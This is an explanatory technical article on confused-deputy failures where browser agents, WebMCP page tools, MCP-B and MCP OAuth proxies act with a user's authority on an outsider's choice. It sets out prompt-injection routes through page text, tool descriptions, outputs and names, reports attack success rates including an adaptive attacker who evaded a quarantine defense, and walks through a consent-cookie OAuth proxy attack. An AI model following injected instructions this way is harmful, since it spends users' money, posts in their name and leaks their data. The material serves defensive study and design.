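# Confused-deputy failures in bridges between browser agents and backend services

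## What a confused deputy is, and how a bridge creates one in the browser

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on an object chosen by a party who has no right to that object. The term dates from 1988, and recent work on AI agents has taken it up again because an agent may hold authority from several sources while it reads text that strangers wrote. A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts in a user's browser, either as a built-in feature or as an extension that the user installs. To reach a mailbox, a local file or a company database, it often sends requests through a protocol bridge, which is software that receives requests in one protocol and reissues them in another, often under a different identity. If the bridge has powers that the party behind a request lacks, and the request does not show who that party is, the party gains those powers without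 anyone having decided to grant them, which is called silent inheritance.

### The compiler at Tymshare

The term comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy tells it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) as a "nearly true story", with inessential details changed. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The engineers had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to the file (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its home directory.

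The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had the license and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

Hardy cannot find a faulty line of code in the compiler. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write anything in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but somebody would have to amend the compiler each time another sensitive file arrived. The output code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the engineers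 added the license, even though that change did not touch the output code. Similarly, a forwarding routine that did no harm while a bridge had no powers of its own can become dangerous once someone gives the bridge a credential.

Authority is what a program can make happen through its credentials, sessions or position. Designation is the choice of an action's object and parameters. The two usually come from the same party, but here the user designated the billing file and the compiler supplied the authority to write to it. In Hardy's phrase, the compiler "serves two masters", the user who runs it and the company that licensed it, and it had no way to specify whose authority a given write should use. Tymshare added a system call "to switch hats", which let the compiler open the debugging file under the user's authority alone. This would have saved the billing records, but the repair did not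 generalize, because some applications soon needed more than two authorities and the system protected other things besides files.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler asked for a file by name without specifying that it was using its license, and the operating system checked whether the compiler had any ground for access. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone who is allowed through. Under ordinary Unix file permissions, for example, a program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

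A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. If Hardy's compiler had used capabilities, it would have held one for the statistics file and received another from the user for the debugging output, so it would not have needed file names. A user without a capability for the billing file would have had none to pass to the compiler, so the attack could not have begun. The Unix file descriptor, the handle a program gets when it opens a file, is a near equivalent. The user's process can open the output file with the user's permissions and pass the descriptor to the compiler.

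Miller and colleagues caution that making programs select the authority they use helps, but a program that tries each authority it holds until one works can still be confused. The stronger requirement is that nobody can designate an object without also supplying the authority to use it. This rules out the Tymshare case, but not every misuse. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a paper on AI agents that hand tasks to one another, includes a proof that if an agent may legitimately write to a destination that outsiders can observe, a capability monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what the agent writes cannot prevent a leak.

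### A formal definition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a definition precise enough to test. A privilege is a pair (o, r): an operation o on a resource r. Priv(p) is the set of privileges that a party p has. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user lacks the privilege;
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy has it;
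3. U sends a request to D;
4. as a consequence of that request, D executes (o, r).

All four conditions hold when U is the Tymshare user, D is the compiler and (o, r) is writing to BILL. Unfortunately, they also hold for writing to STAT, which is part of the compiler's job. The user has no right to alter the statistics file, the compiler does, the user runs the compiler, and as a result the compiler records its statistics.

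So the four conditions are too broad, and Gallo later narrows them by requiring that the request designate the target and that the requester not be entitled to cause the action. The designation requirement excludes the statistics file, because the user never chose it. The words "to cause" exclude ordinary delegation. A customer cannot move money between banks directly but is entitled to cause a payment, so a payment gateway that moves the money on the customer's instruction is not a confused deputy.

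### The browser as deputy

A browser keeps pages from many sites open at once, and some of those sites may be hostile. It separates them by origin, which is the scheme, host and port of a page's address. *The Web Origin Concept* (2011), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, describes the origin as a common scope of authority for browsers. The examples in PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* show that the same host reached over http and over https counts as two origins. The same-origin policy prevents one origin's scripts from reading another origin's data, but a page can still send a request to another origin, as web forms have been able to do since the early days of the web.

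Sites use sessions to recognize signed-in users. After a user signs in, the server gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data containing a session identifier. The browser returns the cookie with later requests to that site, and the server looks up the identifier and treats each request as the user's.

Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) exploits this. In an example from MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a user who is signed in to a bank visits a malicious page. The page contains a form addressed to the bank, with the recipient and amount already filled in, and submits it automatically. If the browser attaches the bank's cookie, the bank finds a valid session and transfers the money, although the attacker never saw the cookie. The IETF's draft standard *Cookies* (2026) traces the problem to ambient authority. The address designates the action and the cookie authorizes it, so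 the browser can attach the cookie to a request for an address that an attacker chose. The browser is the deputy here, like the compiler in the Tymshare case, and the attacker's page corresponds to the Tymshare user.

According to MDN, cross-site request forgery (CSRF) needs a site that changes something in response to a request, relies on cookies alone to identify the user, and accepts parameters that an attacker can predict. The usual defense removes the last condition by having the server put an unpredictable value, a CSRF token, in its own page and carry out a request only if it includes that value. Another defense is to check a header that the browser sets to show whether a request came from a different site. The SameSite setting tells the browser to withhold a cookie from some or all cross-site requests, but MDN recommends it only as an additional defense. *Cross-Site Request Forgery*,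 a survey of these defenses, reports that browser makers' attempt to turn on a moderate form of SameSite by default mostly failed because it broke too many sites, especially their single sign-on.

These defenses all rely on a forged request coming from somewhere other than the bank's own page. A browser agent can open that page and fill in the bank's form. The request then comes from the right site with the right cookie and CSRF token, even if a stranger's web page prompted the agent to send it.

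### One request, from page to backend

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to read a supplier's web page and record the invoice in the company's accounting system. The page's text enters the language model's input next to the user's instruction. If the page includes a sentence telling the agent to change the supplier's bank details, and the agent obeys, that is prompt injection, in which an AI mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction and follows it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases by separating commands from data, so that a database engine can never run data as a command. Prompt injection is harder to fix because a language model does not separate the two; it predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything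 before it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", whose risk designers can reduce but not remove.

The agent now has to reach the accounting system. It may use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which AI applications call tools offered by servers. WebMCP, a proposed browser interface, would let a web page offer its own functions as tools. The agent may instead use native messaging, which lets a browser extension exchange messages with a program on the machine. Chrome for Developers' *Native messaging* describes how, in Chrome, the program registers a file that lists the extensions allowed to contact it. The list identifies the extension but not the page whose text led the extension to send the message.

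Finally, the bridge calls the accounting service with an access token, a string that the service accepts as proof of permission. The token's scope is the set of actions it permits, and its audience is the service the issuer made it for. The token may represent the user or belong to the bridge.

| Step | Identity attached to the message | Who chose the bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Page to agent | The page's origin, known to the browser | The page's author |
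| Agent to bridge | The extension or AI application | The page's author |
| Bridge to backend | The holder of the access token | The page's author |

The identity changes at the agent and again at the bridge, while the right-hand column stays the same in every row. MITRE's *CWE-441*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, defines a confused deputy as a product that forwards a request without preserving its original source, and so appears to be the source itself. In one hardware example, code on a microcontroller is not allowed to read certain protected registers, so it uses a memory-copying component to fetch their contents. The component starts a new transaction under its own identity, and the read succeeds. MITRE recommends carrying the original initiator's identity all the way to the target.

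The backend cannot recover the loss by inspecting the token more closely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a user authorizes an agent only to summarize invoices from an inbox, a message in the inbox asks for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without the read-only limit. The last service authenticates its caller correctly but cannot detect that an email caused the call. Gallo states the point as a theorem: if a rule depends only on the operation and the resource, it must give the same result for two requests that differ only in their history. The proof is close to a tautology, since a rule cannot respond to information it never receives. Any working repair therefore has to bring some of the request's history to the point of decision. A CSRF token does this in a small way, because it shows that the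 request began on the bank's own page. Gallo leaves open how to produce trustworthy evidence of that history for a whole chain of programs, and concedes that a manipulated program might label an action as its own housekeeping.

### Two failures under one name

An over-privileged bridge has more authority than its user. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He et al., 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent has access for administrative work and runs the query. A misdirected bridge has only the user's authority but uses it on behalf of a third party, as when text on a web page gets an agent to forward the user's mail to the page's author.

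The four-part definition covers the salary query, where U is the employee and all four conditions hold. In the forwarded mail case, the first condition fails if U is the user, because users are entitled to forward their own mail. The definition covers that case only if U is the page's author, who has no right to forward the user's mail, and if text on a page counts as a request to the bridge. CSRF has to be read the same way, because the account holder has the right to transfer the money and did nothing except visit a page.

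Writers on agents disagree about which of these to call a confused deputy. Siu and colleagues reserve the term for the over-privileged case. They classify the other as indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions from an unauthenticated source and takes an action that does not serve the user's task. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the term to an agent with legitimate authority when injected text redirects it to an attacker's goal, and *DelegateGuard* describes the classic form of the problem as the use of a user's authority for another party. MITRE notes that the concept can cover most vulnerabilities that involve an active attacker, because the vulnerable program already has the rights that the attacker wants to use.

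The two cases need different remedies, which matters more than what they are called. If the bridge passes the employee's identity to the personnel database, and the database checks the employee's rights, the salary query fails. Passing the user's identity does not stop the forwarded mail, because that identity is what authorizes the request. A check has to consider something else, such as what the user asked for on this occasion. Gallo does this by starting each request with only the privileges the user selected for the task. An agent authorized only to summarize a document therefore cannot validly delete files, even if the user could.

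That still leaves the case where an outsider makes a choice within the task. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that has to order ingredients and finds an instruction on a recipe page specifying which of the user's payment methods to use. They count this as a violation even though the order serves the task, because only the user should pick the payment method. However, their combined formula excuses an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the resulting action serves the user's task, so it would allow the order.

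## WebMCP: page tools that run in the user's signed-in session

WebMCP is a proposed interface for page tools. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) explains that without it, an agent has to work out from screenshots or HTML what each control does, and a change of layout can cause mistakes. The agent could call a separate backend service instead, but according to *WebMCP*, an unofficial guide to the proposal, the developer then has to duplicate the user's login and state on a server. A WebMCP tool runs inside the page, where the user has already signed in, so the agent needs no credential of its own. As a result, anyone who can influence the agent's choice of tool and arguments can also influence what happens in the user's account.

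### Registering and calling a tool

A page registers a tool by giving the browser a name, a description in ordinary language, an input schema that lists the parameters and their types, and a function to run. A discussion forum might register a tool for posting comments like this:

```
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "postComment",
  description: "Post a comment in the thread the user is reading.",
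  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: { text: { type: "string" } },
    required: ["text"]
  },
  execute: async ({ text }) => {
    await sendComment(text);
    return "Comment posted.";
  }
});
```

Here `sendComment` stands for the code that already runs when a reader presses the forum's Post button. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *WebMCP*, requires the browser to reject a second tool with the same name. A page can add and remove tools as its content changes. The tools belong to the page that registered them, so the next page the user opens has to register its own.

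An agent can discover a tool only by visiting the page that provides it (Chrome for Developers, 2026). The agent may be part of the browser, an extension, or a chat widget in a web page. Extensions and widgets use two calls (Klepper and Beaufort, *Imperative API*, 2026). `getTools` returns each available tool's name, description, schema and origin, and `executeTool` runs a tool with arguments the agent supplies. The language model reads the descriptions along with the user's request and picks a tool. In an example from Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, an agent's request to book a consultation consists of the tool's name and four arguments: a date, a time, a person's name and an email address. The browser runs the tool and returns the result, which the model also reads.

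### Why the session comes with the function

The registered function is ordinary JavaScript in the page. Microsoft says tools have the same access as the page's other code, including the signed-in state. So when `sendComment` contacts the forum's server, its request carries the user's cookie and the forum's CSRF token, as it would after a click.

Suppose the user asks an agent to summarize a thread, and one comment tells AI agents to post an advertisement. If the agent obeys, it calls `postComment` with the advertiser's text, so an action the advertiser chose runs with the authority of the user's session. The server accepts the comment because the user is allowed to post. Microsoft points out that tools do not bypass a site's authentication or authorization checks, but those checks only block actions the user isn't allowed to take, such as an ordinary reader using a moderator's powers.

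A WebMCP tool has its own function, so the forum's developers can mark each request from that function as a tool call before it reaches the server. They can't do this when an agent clicks the Post button. They would know that a tool had run, but not who chose the words. The function that Klepper and Beaufort document receives the arguments and a cancellation signal. At a meeting in April 2026, Dominic Farolino of Google said that his prototype also gave the function the caller's origin. This would let the forum distinguish a partner site's call from one by its own page, but the agent would still appear to be the source of the advertisement.

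### The draft, the trials and the products

The WebMCP draft comes from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, part of the W3C, the main standards body for the web. The draft is neither a W3C standard nor on the track to become one. The group began writing a specification after a meeting in December 2025, and notes from a W3C Community Group date the Chrome team's early preview to February 10, 2026. According to Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, the editors removed two functions in March, and the whole interface later moved to a different browser object.

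Chrome's version of WebMCP is in an origin trial, a time-limited program in which live websites can use an experimental feature. Chrome for Developers (2026) announced the trial, which started with Chrome 149, on June 9. Google planned to end the trial with Chrome 156 and ship WebMCP in Chrome 157, according to Chromestatus, its tracker for browser features. The interface documentation by Klepper and Beaufort, updated on November 26, still describes it as an origin trial and lists additions for Chrome 159 and 160. Microsoft also has an origin trial, which requires Edge 159 or later according to its documentation of December 2.

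People can already use WebMCP outside developers' test pages. Southern (2026) reported in August, in *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*, that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting it into live products. The status table in the unofficial guide *WebMCP*, checked on November 5, lists ChatGPT Desktop as supporting it, the Brave browser as experimenting with it in its assistant, Leo, and Firefox's and Safari's positions as under discussion. Review notes in *Incubation*, from the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), describe Mozilla as interested and monitoring developments, and WebKit, which develops Safari's engine, as negative.

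### MCP-B: an early extension with the same design

Alex Nahas built MCP-B, a browser extension that connects an AI agent to tools offered by web pages, before Chrome had its own version. Its ideas contributed to the WebMCP draft. MCP-B is a very simple protocol bridge that turns an agent's MCP tool call into an action by a signed-in page. *Known Security Issues With WebMCP* (Nahas, 2025), published on the project's GitHub wiki in September 2025, lists eight problems with this arrangement.

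Nahas writes that MCP-B "essentially allows backdooring apps by using existing user session credentials". With an ordinary MCP server, the user typically grants the agent specific scopes through OAuth, a standard for letting one application act on a person's behalf in another. With MCP-B, the site's owner decides which functions to offer, and the agent runs them with the user's full session. The user can't give the agent less access than they have. This is silent inheritance because the user signed in to the site and installed the extension but never decided what the agent could do there.

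The site's logs also record the agent's actions under the user's session, so an auditor cannot tell whether the user or the agent deleted a record. Nahas proposes OAuth delegation under the RFC 8693 standard, which lets a token identify both the agent and the user it acts for. A server could then log the two separately and refuse some actions to agents. However, delegation would not prevent the forum advertisement if the user had given the agent permission to post comments.

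MCP-B also connected automatically to any page that offered tools, including pages the user never chose to open, such as a pop-up or the end of a redirect. Nahas describes how data could then move from a banking site to a malicious site if both offered tools. The same-origin policy would not prevent this, because the agent could read the data through the bank's tool and pass it as an argument to a tool on the other page. Nahas suggests asking the user before each new connection, showing the tools the page offers, and warning the user if new ones appear later, since a site could offer harmless tools at first and add a dangerous one once connected.

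The WebMCP draft keeps the session reuse, one of its selling points. It restricts which other websites can see a tool, but an agent can see the tool as soon as the page registers it. The agent's developers decide whether to ask the user first. Google's plan on Chromestatus likewise makes agents responsible for getting consent before sensitive information passes to a site or between origins.

### Huang's threat list

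In November 2025, Victor Huang of Microsoft presented the community group with *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), a list of threats. Huang assumes that agents can take on the user's identity from the browser, know personal details such as browsing history and payment information, and use context from several websites. The list gives three routes for prompt injection. An attacker can put instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads before choosing a tool. Instructions can arrive in a tool's output, either because the site put them there or because the tool returned content such as a stranger's email. The arguments to a tool can also carry instructions aimed at an AI system on the website's side.

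The list also includes a threat in the opposite direction, where the site obtains personal information from the agent. A dress shop's search tool might reasonably ask for a size and a price. A malicious version could add parameters for age, pregnancy and location, and a helpful agent that knew the answers might fill them in. The agent is the deputy here because it has access to the user's personal information, while the site designates which facts it wants by listing them in the input schema. The shop needs no hidden instruction and never touches the user's sessions on other sites.

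Huang also asks what a tool named `finalizeCart` does. It could show the contents of a shopping cart or complete the purchase. An agent that guesses wrong might spend money when the user only wanted to look. The slides describe this as not really a security concern, though one of the safety hints Chrome later added addresses it.

Huang thought the group had identified 70 to 80 percent of the threats, according to the minutes of a December 2025 meeting (W3C, *WebML CG Teleconference*, 2025). Johann Hofmann of Google suggested excluding attacks on a website's own AI from the threat model, perhaps with a note in the specification, and said the specification could make user consent mandatory for some actions. By May 2026 the group still had no draft of a formal threat model, but it resolved to start early review with the W3C's architecture, security and privacy groups (W3C minutes, 2026).

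### Which controls the browser enforces

WebMCP has two controls that the browser enforces and three hints that a page's developers can attach to a tool. The draft also lets a running tool request input from the user.

| Control | Who sets it | Who enforces it | If nobody sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tools` permissions policy | The site and any page that embeds it | The browser | The main page and frames of the same origin can register tools |
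| `exposedTo` | The page registering the tool | The browser | Agents can see the tool, but other origins cannot |
| `readOnlyHint` | The page registering the tool | No one; agents can take it into account | The tool counts as possibly changing data |
| `untrustedContentHint` | The page registering the tool | No one; agents can take it into account | The output has no warning |
| `consequentialHint` | The page registering the tool | The agent or browser, if its developers chose to | The tool has no marker calling for confirmation |
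| `requestUserInteraction` | The tool's function, while running | The page's own code | The function continues without asking |

**The `tools` policy** decides which documents can register tools. A site can turn the feature off entirely, and a page that embeds a frame from another origin must add `allow="tools"` before the frame can register any. The policy doesn't depend on how a page describes its tools, so a page can't bypass it with a false description. However, an embedding page can still give permission to an untrustworthy frame. The policy also applies to a whole document, so it can't allow the forum's own script while blocking an advertising script on the same page.

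**`exposedTo`** lists the other origins that can see and run a tool. The forum must list its partner's origin when it registers `postComment`, and the partner's page must name the forum's origin when it looks for tools. Since the browser knows each page's real origin, a hostile site cannot get access by pretending to be the partner. If the forum lists the wrong site, though, that site can post comments as the user. In its guidance on tool security, Chrome for Developers (2026) advises listing only origins that the developer would trust to act for the user. It advises similar caution with read-only tools, since a list of someone's favorite products can reveal a good deal about them.

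The community group settled on this control on April 16, 2026. A frame may have information that the page around it should not see, according to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), so the group resolved to specify exposure to other origins when a page registers a tool, in combination with the permissions policy. Members disagreed about the default. Hofmann wanted tools in a frame hidden from both the surrounding page and the agent. He worried that if a bank offered tools for making transactions, an attacker could use text on the surrounding page to persuade the agent to call them, without having to call them directly. Yoav Weiss preferred to expose tools to agents but not to other origins, as Chrome's current interface does. Farolino argued that an attacker could do the same thing by tricking the user, and that the embedded site should check who was embedding it.

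`exposedTo` therefore does not resolve Hofmann's worry about the bank. It stops the surrounding page from calling the bank's tool directly, but the agent can still see both the tool and the attacker's text. If the surrounding page also grants the `tools` permission, the main protection on the site's side is the bank's control over where its pages may be embedded. Hofmann also raised the related problem of tools that start out helpful and later feed misleading text to the agent. An origin check would not catch this, because the origin has not changed.

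The three hints work differently because they are the site's statements about itself. The forum's scripts can already post comments with the user's session, so a malicious forum doesn't need a false hint to trick an agent into doing so. A false hint is useful to a site when the agent can contribute something the site lacks, such as personal details, data from another site, or the user's apparent agreement to a purchase.

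`readOnlyHint` marks a tool as one that only reads data. An agent might skip confirmation for such tools, so a shop could label a purchasing tool as read-only and get an order without the user seeing a prompt. The browser does not check the label against what the function does. Search Engine Journal reports that Chrome advises agent builders to assume a tool can change data unless its page marks it as read-only, but this handles only missing labels, not false ones.

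**`untrustedContentHint`** marks a tool's output as including material the site does not vouch for, such as comments or reviews. Klepper and Beaufort describe it as a reason for the agent to clean the output or separate it from instructions. The default is `false`, so the hint is missing if an honest site forgets to set it, and a site that wants to inject instructions would leave it off. The hint applies to the whole tool, so a tool that returns both official announcements and users' replies cannot label them separately. If the forum's thread-reading tool had this hint, a careful agent would have reason to distrust the advertiser's comment, but the model could still follow the instructions in it.

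**`consequentialHint`** marks actions that are significant or hard to reverse, such as booking a flight or transferring money, so that an agent or browser can require confirmation first. It is most useful on an honest site whose content comes from strangers. If the forum marked `postComment` as consequential, the user could refuse to post the advertisement, provided the prompt showed the actual text and the user read it. If a dishonest site leaves off the hint, the agent has to judge the risk from the tool's name and description, which the same site wrote. According to Chrome for Developers, Google's example extension for trying out WebMCP always trusts hints of this kind so that developers can see how they change an agent's behavior.

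If a site sets no hints, an agent should assume by default that the tool can change data, but it gets no warning about the output or about serious consequences. A developer's careless omission is therefore less risky on the first point than on the other two.

**`requestUserInteraction`** was a method in the Web Machine Learning Community Group's April draft. A tool's function could call it partway through, for example to show a confirmation dialog, and continue after the user answered. The draft listed the method but left its steps as "TODO: fill this out". The check works well on an honest site, whose code can show the final price or recipient before acting, but a dishonest site can skip the request or write a misleading question, and the browser does not check the wording. At the December meeting, participants also discussed how to avoid having both the site and the agent ask the user,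 and how attackers might abuse website text that appears in the browser's own dialogs.

While preparing for outside review, the community group acknowledged that the draft had no binding rules against misusing tools that perform sensitive operations. It also acknowledged that tools could request more personal data than they needed, and left agent developers to handle that risk. The group had not yet written its analysis of how an agent might carry information from one origin to another. Nahas lists such transfers first among the problems for MCP-B, and the group believes the risk exists for any agent that browses several sites, with or without WebMCP.

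### Scripts that share an origin

A forum's page often runs third-party scripts, such as advertising or analytics code. When the page loads them directly, they run with the page's origin, and neither the `tools` policy nor `exposedTo` distinguishes them from the forum's own code. Participants in the April meeting discussed an issue titled "Protecting tools from 3P scripts in the top-level context" ("3P" means third-party). The resulting resolution covers other origins but not third-party scripts that share the page's origin.

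In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who controls one of these scripts. The script can register its own tools, claim a useful tool name before the site does, or try to remove and replace the site's tools. Like a dishonest site, it already has access to the user's session on that page, and the attacker uses WebMCP to influence the agent. In the main experiments, an attack counted as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and the attacker received data from it.

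Phalanx gives a script an unforgeable handle when the script registers a tool, and any script must present that handle to remove or replace the tool. As with the capabilities described earlier, knowing the tool's name is not enough. Attempts to remove or overwrite a legitimate tool succeeded 20 out of 20 times without the handles and 0 out of 20 times with them.

These tests used a polyfill, which is JavaScript that imitates a browser feature. Lee and colleagues expect a native version to be stronger, because the browser could protect the interface before any page script ran. The 100 percent success rate without protection may not carry over to Chrome. The April draft already rejected duplicate names, and a page removed a tool through a signal it had supplied at registration. An attacking script would have to get around those rules or interfere with the code that uses them.

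The other half of Phalanx deals with prompt injection. A quarantine agent reads tool descriptions and results but cannot call tools, while a privileged agent can call them and receives only content that has passed inspection. The two agents use the same language model. Lee and colleagues made 80 attempts with malicious descriptions and 80 with malicious return values, at each of four levels of defense:

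| Defense | Successful attacks through descriptions | Successful attacks through return values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Trust labels only | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Removing text by fixed rules | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Inspection by the quarantine agent | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

The labels alone did almost nothing. They marked the attacker's tools as trusted because those tools had valid handles, and Lee and colleagues think this misled the agent. Removing text by rule worked poorly when a tool's name suited the task. With the same malicious content, the attack success rate rose from 0 percent for an irrelevant name to 70 percent for a name that sounded like an essential step. The quarantine agent blocked all 80 attacks made through descriptions. The agents completed 56 of 80 tasks, compared with 61 of 80 without an attack, a difference that was not statistically significant.

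The two return-value attacks that succeeded also depended on tool names. One malicious tool returned text telling the agent to call a second tool, which would send out the data. In both cases the agent called the second tool because of its name, before the quarantine agent had any returned text to inspect. The second tool's description and result were harmless, so inspecting them would not have helped.

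The attacks in the table were fixed in advance, but Lee and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the quarantine agent's instructions and could revise an attack after seeing whether it worked. That attacker got 15 of 16 malicious descriptions past the defense, with a median of one rewrite, by moving the message into the tool's name. The result for descriptions is therefore good evidence that the defense works against known attacks, but weak evidence that it works against an attacker who adapts. Lee and colleagues propose delaying every call until the system has checked all the information the agent can see, including names.

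Text that a tool has returned stays in the agent's conversation history after the tool is removed. In another experiment, a tool on one page returned an instruction to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to a second page. The attack succeeded 80 percent of the time with no defense and 70 percent when the system deleted the tool on leaving the first page. The success rate fell to zero when the system also stopped treating the old results in the history as trusted. WebMCP ties tools to the page that registered them, but this protects the user only if the agent's developers also limit trust in the text those tools return.

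The ownership handles solve only part of the original problem, because they show that a script has the right handle but not who wrote it. An advertising script that registers a tool gets a handle on the same terms as the forum's code. Chrome's `getTools` now reports a tool's origin, which Lee and colleagues found missing from the tool list they examined, but the origin is the same for both scripts. JavaScript has no reliable way to identify which script made a call, since a malicious script can fake the available clues. Even if the browser could identify the advertising script, it could determine only that the forum had loaded it, and sites load many scripts without wanting them to offer tools.

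Lee and colleagues recommend that browsers supply a trustworthy identity for each script and that sites declare which scripts they trust, much as sites can already list permitted sources of content. They did not test either proposal. They also warn that the handles can themselves create confused deputies. If the forum's code has a helper function that removes any tool on request, the advertising script can call it to remove `postComment`. The helper then uses the forum's handle on a tool that the advertising script chose, as Hardy's compiler used its license on a file that the user named.

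## MCP proxy servers: one user's OAuth consent reused for another client

A WebMCP tool runs in the signed-in page, so it can use the user's browser session. A remote MCP server has no such session and needs another way into the user's account. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) found 7,973 live remote servers. About 30 percent used OAuth, 29 percent used fixed keys, and 41 percent let anyone call their tools, although most of the open servers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations. OAuth is the usual choice when many users each link their own account. A mistake in that linking can give a stranger's program access to an account without any prompt injection.

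### An OAuth authorization in order

Suppose Maria wants a desktop assistant to read her invoices in an online accounting service. In OAuth terms, the assistant is the client, and the accounting service runs an authorization server that asks for her consent and issues tokens.

1. The client registers with the authorization server. It receives an identifier, called a client ID, and gives a redirect address where it will collect the result.
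2. The client opens Maria's browser at the authorization server. The link contains the client ID, the redirect address, the scopes the client wants and a random value called `state`.
3. Maria signs in, and the authorization server shows a consent screen.
4. If she agrees, the authorization server sends her browser to the redirect address with a short-lived authorization code and the same `state`.
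5. The client checks `state` and sends the code to the authorization server, which returns an access token.
6. The client attaches the token to its requests for invoices.

Whoever controls the redirect address receives the authorization code, so the authorization server needs a record of each client's addresses. The `state` value lets the client check that a response belongs to an authorization it started. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification also requires clients to use PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The client generates a secret, puts a value derived from it in the authorization link, and later presents the secret along with the code, so someone who intercepts only the code cannot exchange it for a token.

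### Why MCP servers become proxies

Developers traditionally register a client by hand, once for each service. This is impractical for MCP, where any AI application may need to connect to any server. Dynamic client registration instead lets a program register itself the first time it connects, with nobody reviewing the request. However, most companies don't allow this on their existing authorization servers, since it invites spam and phishing. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth*, an account of flaws the company found in deployed servers, reports that only 27 of 660 authorization servers supported dynamic registration.

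Many companies therefore put a proxy between MCP clients and the accounting service. The proxy has its own authorization server, which lets new MCP clients register. The accounting service treats the proxy as a single client, with a fixed client ID that the proxy's operator registered by hand. Authorization involves two OAuth flows, one inside the other, and produces two tokens. The client uses an MCP token to call the proxy, and the proxy uses a separate service token to call the accounting service. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in detail, 81 obtained access to another service in this way.

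Like other protocol bridges, the proxy changes the identity on a request, so the accounting service receives the same client ID whichever program made the request.

### How a second client gets in

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the project's official guidance, describes a confused deputy failure that requires four conditions:

- The proxy uses a fixed client ID at the third-party service.
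- The proxy lets new clients register themselves.
- The third party's authorization server leaves a cookie in the browser that records the user's consent.
- The proxy does not ask for consent to each client before it forwards the user.

Suppose Maria uses the accounting proxy to connect her assistant, client A, to the accounting service. The proxy redirects her browser to the service, which displays a consent screen for giving the proxy access. She agrees, and the service sets a cookie in her browser so that it can skip the consent screen next time.

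Later an outsider registers client B at the proxy with a redirect address the outsider controls. The outsider then gets Maria to open a link that starts an authorization for client B. The proxy forwards her browser as before. The accounting service finds its cookie, skips the consent screen and returns a code to the proxy. The proxy generates its own code for client B and sends it to the outsider's address. Client B exchanges that code for an MCP token and can now use the proxy's tools on Maria's account.

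| | Client A | Client B |
|---|---|---|
| Client ID at the proxy | A's own | B's own |
| Client ID at the accounting service | The proxy's | The proxy's |
| Consent screen Maria sees | One for the proxy | None |
| Who receives the proxy's code | Client A | The outsider |

The accounting service can't tell the two authorizations apart because the information that distinguishes them stays at the proxy. PKCE doesn't help, because it protects against intercepted authorization codes, and here client B started the authorization itself and has the correct code verifier.

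The case fits Gallo's definition if U is the outsider, D is the proxy and the privilege is reading Maria's invoices. The outsider lacks that privilege, the proxy has it, and the proxy uses it at the outsider's request. It is also silent inheritance, because Maria approved only the proxy. She never approved any client by name, not even client A, which she was using when she gave her consent.

### What each repair removes

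The main fix is to record consent for each client. The Model Context Protocol guidance requires a proxy to keep a list of the client IDs each user has approved and to check it before forwarding the browser. When client B appears, the proxy finds no approval and shows Maria its own consent page. This removes one of the conditions for the failure, the missing consent step. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP server* likewise tells developers to show their own dialog before sending users to a third party.

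The consent page has to name the client, list the scopes at the third-party service and show the redirect address, because a client may have registered under a familiar name. Zhou and colleagues found that 72 of the 119 servers they studied did not display the address. The page also relies on a person to answer it, but a browser agent may press the button instead.

**Exact redirect matching** protects approvals that users have already given, though it removes none of the four conditions. Without it, an outsider could start an authorization under client A's ID with a different redirect address. The proxy would find Maria's approval of client A and send the code to the outsider. The guidance therefore requires the address to match the registered one character for character. Zhou and colleagues found weak checks on 28 servers, 15 of which accepted an entirely different domain.

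Matching does not stop client B from using an address it registered itself. To guard against that, a proxy can restrict registration, for example to addresses on the user's own machine or on approved domains. Obsidian Security saw some live servers doing this and recommends it as an additional defense. The restriction narrows the open-registration condition because an outsider can no longer register an address that delivers codes to their own server.

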